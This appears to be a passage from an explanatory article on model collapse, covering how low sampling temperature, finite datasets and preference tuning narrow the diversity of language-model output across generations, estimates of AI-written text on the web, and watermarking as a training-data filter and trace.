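A bell curve shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a single number describes each text, such as how gloomy a story is, and these numbers follow a bell curve in human writing. A model learns the curve perfectly and then samples at a temperature of T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T. For a bell curve with variance σ², this gives

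exp(−x²/(2σ²))^(1/T) = exp(−x²/(2Tσ²))

which is another bell curve, with variance Tσ². At T = 0.7, the output has 70% of the variance of human writing. If a second model learns only from this output and samples in the same way, its output has 49%. After ten generations, 0.7¹⁰ is left, or about 3%.

Original human text limits the damage. Suppose it makes up half of each generation's training data, and let v(n) be the variance of the nth training set as a share of the human variance. Both halves have the same average, so the variance of the mixture is the average of the two variances:

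v(n+1) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × v(n)

The training data settles at 0.5/0.65, or about 77%, and the model's output at 70% of that, or 54%. If human text made up only 10% of each training set, the training data would settle at 27%.

The calculation illustrates a mechanism and isn't a forecast. It assumes that each generation has unlimited data, fits a bell curve with exactly the right variance, and applies the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. It also assumes that nobody selects or edits the output. At a temperature of 1, the only setting that some of the newest commercial models accept, the variance wouldn't shrink at all.

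### Three causes of narrowing

Low temperature, finite datasets and preference tuning are three separate causes of narrowing that people often treat as one. A finite dataset can miss rare words. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws, and if it doesn't appear, a model trained only on those draws won't learn to write it. Preference tuning makes some words more likely because raters prefer them or a reward model scores them higher.

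The table shows how each cause would change the probability of "grey" in the weather sentence, starting from 20%. Each model learns only from the output of the one before. The first row gives the average and standard deviation over many repetitions, and the other rows assume unlimited samples.

| Cause | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1,000 samples per generation | 20% ± 1 | 20% ± 2 | 20% ± 4 |
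| Temperature of 0.7 | 12% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| Tuning that doubles the odds of "overcast" | 11% | 3% | 0.02% |
| Tuning that doubles the odds of "grey" | 33% | 67% | 99.6% |

Finite sampling favors neither word. Each chain of models eventually keeps only one of them, but 20% of chains keep "grey", so its average share across chains stays at 20%. A low temperature always favors the word that is already more common. Tuning can favor a rare word, so it can spread "delve" through later training data and drive out the alternatives. Larger datasets reduce the loss of words from finite sampling, but not the effects of low temperature or tuning.

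### Experiments on model collapse

The best-known study of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It defines collapse as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of later models, which then represent reality inaccurately. In the early stage, a model loses rare content. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

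Their theory mainly concerns finite samples. They prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of draws from the previous one, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even though each variance estimate is unbiased. This can take a very long time. The typical variance falls by about 1% per generation with 100 draws, and by about one part in a million with a million draws. In datasets as large as the web, finite sampling therefore mostly affects content that appears only a few times.

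Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model, on Wikipedia articles. The model read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) interpret the results in an earlier version of the paper as a temporary rise in perplexity on real text, followed by a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so keeping original text wasn't the only difference.

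Later models wrote more passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Given an opening about medieval church towers, the second model in the chain put a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The first model was unreliable too, since it described a church as 18th-century and also dated it to the late 19th century.

This experiment can't separate the causes of the narrowing. The models wrote their text with beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations. That alone would push the output toward passages to which the first model assigned high probability. The dataset was also finite, and each round of fine-tuning added errors. The researchers varied how much original data they kept but not the method of generating text.

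*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), which compares texts only at fixed sizes, measured variety more directly. It repeatedly fine-tuned models on their predecessors' output and found that vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied with each generation, especially in creative tasks. Neither study compared sampling temperatures or tested whether the style of a preference-tuned model comes to dominate later models' output. The evidence for those two causes comes from calculations like the ones above and from experiments on a single generation.

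### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the simplest version of these experiments, each generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that real datasets accumulate, and argued that adding model output to the existing data avoids collapse instead of delaying it.

The bell curve example shows why accumulating data helps against finite sampling. Suppose each generation estimates the average gloominess of stories from M texts, and the variance of gloominess stays at σ². The first estimate has an error with variance σ²/M. If each generation's texts replace the earlier data, each new estimate adds another error with the same variance. After n generations the total variance is nσ²/M, which grows without limit.

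If the data accumulate, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the pool. Its error counts 1/k as much, so it adds only 1/k² as much variance:

total = σ²/M × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing real and synthetic data mitigates collapse in several kinds of models, including linear models and softmax classifiers, which resemble the last step of a language model.

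Accumulation is much less effective against a low temperature. If every model samples at 0.7 and adds its output to the pool, the variance of the pool falls to 53% of its original value after ten generations and to about 28% after a hundred. It keeps falling because the original text makes up a shrinking share of the pool. If people wrote half of every new batch, the variance would settle at 77%, as before. When the sampler narrows the output, the pool therefore needs new human text as well as the old.

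Training each generation on more data can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. If each dataset were at least twice as large as the last, the errors from finite sampling would add up to at most twice the first error (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), even with full replacement. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, a 2026 paper on how recursive training affects variable selection, likewise lists a growing sample size among the conditions for stability, along with the quality of the first model and the share of real data. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

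### What counts as collapse

Researchers define collapse differently, so they can agree on a result and still disagree about whether it shows collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. Some count any increase in a model's error on real data, while others require the increase to be catastrophic or the error to grow without limit. There are also definitions based on the loss of variance, the loss of rare cases, the appearance of content that doesn't exist in the real data, and how much a model gains from additional data.

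For example, the error of an image model that generated faces about doubled on a standard measure by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had leveled off. The bell curve that settles at 77% would count as collapse by the first definition but not by the second.

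The same ambiguity affects claims about tiny amounts of AI text. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small share can be enough. This sounds alarming, but a model can stop improving when its error is already tiny. With 99.9% human text, the bell curve settles at 99.97% of the human variance. More data would never close the remaining gap, but nobody would notice it. (The proof concerns a different mathematical setting, so the gap there could be larger.)

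*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a definition of collapse should describe what happens in a single chain of models, because a developer trains only one. In the "grey" example, the average over many chains stays constant, even though every chain eventually loses one of the two words.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theoretical model which predicts that generations of learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of degrading it. The networks in this model are much simpler than language models, and a stable dataset can still be less diverse than the original.

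Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers delete all earlier data. They take the threat to rare content more seriously and think researchers should pay more attention to the loss of diversity already happening. Their argument seems right for errors from finite sampling, but it is weaker for sampling settings and tuning, which push every generation in the same direction.

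### How much of the web is AI text

The risk depends partly on how much AI text gets into the data. Several groups have estimated its share of the web with detectors that look for patterns typical of AI writing:

- For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used a detector called Open Pangram and didn't correct for its errors.
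- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages in many languages from the same archive. They used Open Pangram for every page and a second detector for pages with English text, and they corrected for both detectors' errors.
- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, examined English pages that the Internet Archive had saved for the first time between August 2022 and May 2025.
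- The firm Graphite counted articles among 65,000 web addresses, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

| Study | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages online in August 2026 | About 24% |
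| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages online in August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles since November 2024 | About half |

The shares are higher for new pages because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The figure of over a third is uncertain because, according to the Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages in a sample state their publication date, and these may not be typical.

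Two studies used the same detector and the same archive but found AI text shares of 10% and 33% for English pages, a difference that is harder to explain. The correction for missed pages accounts for only part of it. On benchmark texts, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from before 2022. At those rates, it would flag about 27% of pages if the true share were 33%, which is still far more than 10%.

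The rest of the gap probably comes from how the teams used the detector. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They may also have used a lower threshold for flagging AI editing, since Bestvater and colleagues flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

The published interval for the corrected estimate, 32.2% to 33.4%, is also too narrow. Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of English AI text, depending on the benchmark. If 27% of pages were flagged, that range alone would allow a true share of about 23% to 36%. The second detector did hardly better than chance on web pages, so it adds little evidence. In the one available benchmark for other languages, Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI text, so the estimate of 17% for pages without English is even less reliable.

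It is much clearer that the share of AI text is rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that across all languages it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. About four fifths of the increase came from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses. The share was only 11.6% on the most connected sites, so a company that draws more heavily on well-known sites would collect less AI text.

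Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become more uniform. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning. The average similarity between AI pages was 0.070, compared with 0.053 between other pages. Both figures are low, and the AI pages may be more similar only because they cover a narrower range of subjects, such as marketing. Similarity in style didn't rise significantly with the share of AI text, but the test covered only 33 months and could have missed a moderate change.

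Bestvater and colleagues' word counts show signs of a spreading style. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023, and so were words such as "tapestry" and "pivotal". The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as frequent, though still rare. Some of the increase may come from people who have picked up these habits from AI. These counts are the best evidence that tuned models' preferences are entering the text that later models could learn from, but they don't show what those models will learn.

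### AI text in training sets

There seems to be no published estimate of how much AI text a major training set contains. The share of AI text in a web crawl isn't a good substitute, because developers filter the crawl, remove duplicates and add other sources. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an open training set of 15 trillion tokens, all taken from 96 releases of Common Crawl. Most of those releases are from before ChatGPT, so the original version of the set probably contains much less AI text than a crawl from 2026.

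Filters remove some machine-made text. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a 2026 study of tools used against AI crawlers, examined a program that traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated pages. The researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filtering process, and it kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. They found one such page in 443 million documents from the real dataset. A fluent chatbot article would probably pass much more often, because these filters measure the surface quality of a text, not who wrote it. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), experiments on model collapse don't provide a procedure for judging an unlabeled collection of text either.

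A web crawl also mixes the output of many models, whereas most collapse experiments train one model on its own text. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the damage persists in such a mixture. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* found that variety among models reduces it. The benefit may be limited if different models write similar text, for example by all comparing time to a river.

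### How curated AI text can help

Developers also deliberately train models on AI-generated text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes using language models to rewrite web pages in formats such as tutorials. One combination of model and format produced more than 10 million documents. Rewriting can preserve the facts on the pages while replacing their many authors' styles with one model's style.

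*Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that careless use of synthetic data may cause a model to collapse, while curation may prevent collapse or even improve the model. In an example from Sander and colleagues' paper on TextSeal, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers discarded wrong, unfinished and repetitive solutions, as well as problems that the student, a 3-billion-parameter model, could already solve. After the student trained on the remaining 2,400 solutions, its accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 64.5% to 75.5%.

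The filter compares each of the teacher's answers with a known solution, which adds information that the raw output doesn't have. But it does nothing to preserve unusual methods. If the teacher solves a problem in one way 95% of the time, almost all of the student's training examples for that problem will use that method.

When users choose which model outputs to publish, their preferences can make text less varied, even if each choice is sensible. Suppose a model writes two versions of the weather sentence, the user posts the better one online, and the next model learns only from these posts. If users choose "overcast" over "grey" 60% of the time when the versions differ, the share of "grey" falls from 20% to 16.8% after one generation and to 2.7% after ten. Readers see their preferred word more often with each generation, but a slight preference has nearly eliminated the alternative. Accuracy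 and average ratings would not reveal this loss, so developers who curate synthetic data also need to measure its variety.

### Watermarks as a filter and as a trace

A watermark could help a developer keep AI text out of training data. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by origin among the remedies for collapse, and Sander and colleagues mention that one use of TextSeal is to prevent a model from training on its own output. The developer can set a watermark detector's false-alarm rate in advance, unlike that of a detector that looks for an AI style, so filtering needn't discard people's writing just because it sounds like a chatbot's.

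The main limitation is that each company can detect only the watermarks it has a key for. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text, a company's own models wrote a third of those, and its detector catches 63% of them, the rate TextSeal achieved on short answers. Filtering would lower the share of AI pages only from 24% to about 20%. Shared detectors would help, but they would still miss older text, heavily edited text and text from models without a watermark. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks too easy to circumvent and suggest verifying human authorship instead.

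Watermarked text that gets past the filter can leave a trace in a model trained on it, an effect called radioactivity. Sander and colleagues tested this by having the teacher write its solutions with TextSeal, plain Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text or no watermark. They gave each student the text it had trained on and recorded which token it gave the highest probability at every step. With all three watermarks, the students' predictions favored tokens with high keyed scores. For TextSeal, the probability of such a result by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A company could use this test to find out whether a competitor has trained on its model's output.

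Watermarking had no clear effect on the students' accuracy. Students trained on TextSeal's text scored 79.9%, compared with 78.8% for Gumbel-max, 75.2% for SynthID-Text and 75.5% for text with no watermark. The students had trained on different numbers of solutions, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,991 solutions for each. The student trained on unwatermarked text then scored 78.8%, despite having less data than before, which suggests that differences of a few points are mostly noise.

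Plain Gumbel-max reduced the amount of usable text. Only 39.8% of its solutions passed the quality filter, compared with 48.0% without a watermark, probably because Gumbel-max can repeat the same text in a loop and the filter removes such solutions.

This carry-over could plausibly make a student's output less diverse, though no study appears to have shown that it does. Suppose that under a company's key, the sampler always writes "overcast" after "was cold and". The 80/20 odds are guaranteed only on average over keys, and the student learns from text written with one key. Given enough examples, it would learn to write "overcast" every time, even when it samples without a watermark. The effect would be strongest for common phrases, because the student sees each rare phrase only a few times.

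The radioactivity test shows that students learn some of these preferences, but not how strong the preferences are in newly written text. To find out, researchers could train students on text written with one key, with many keys and with none, then compare how much each student's repeated answers vary.
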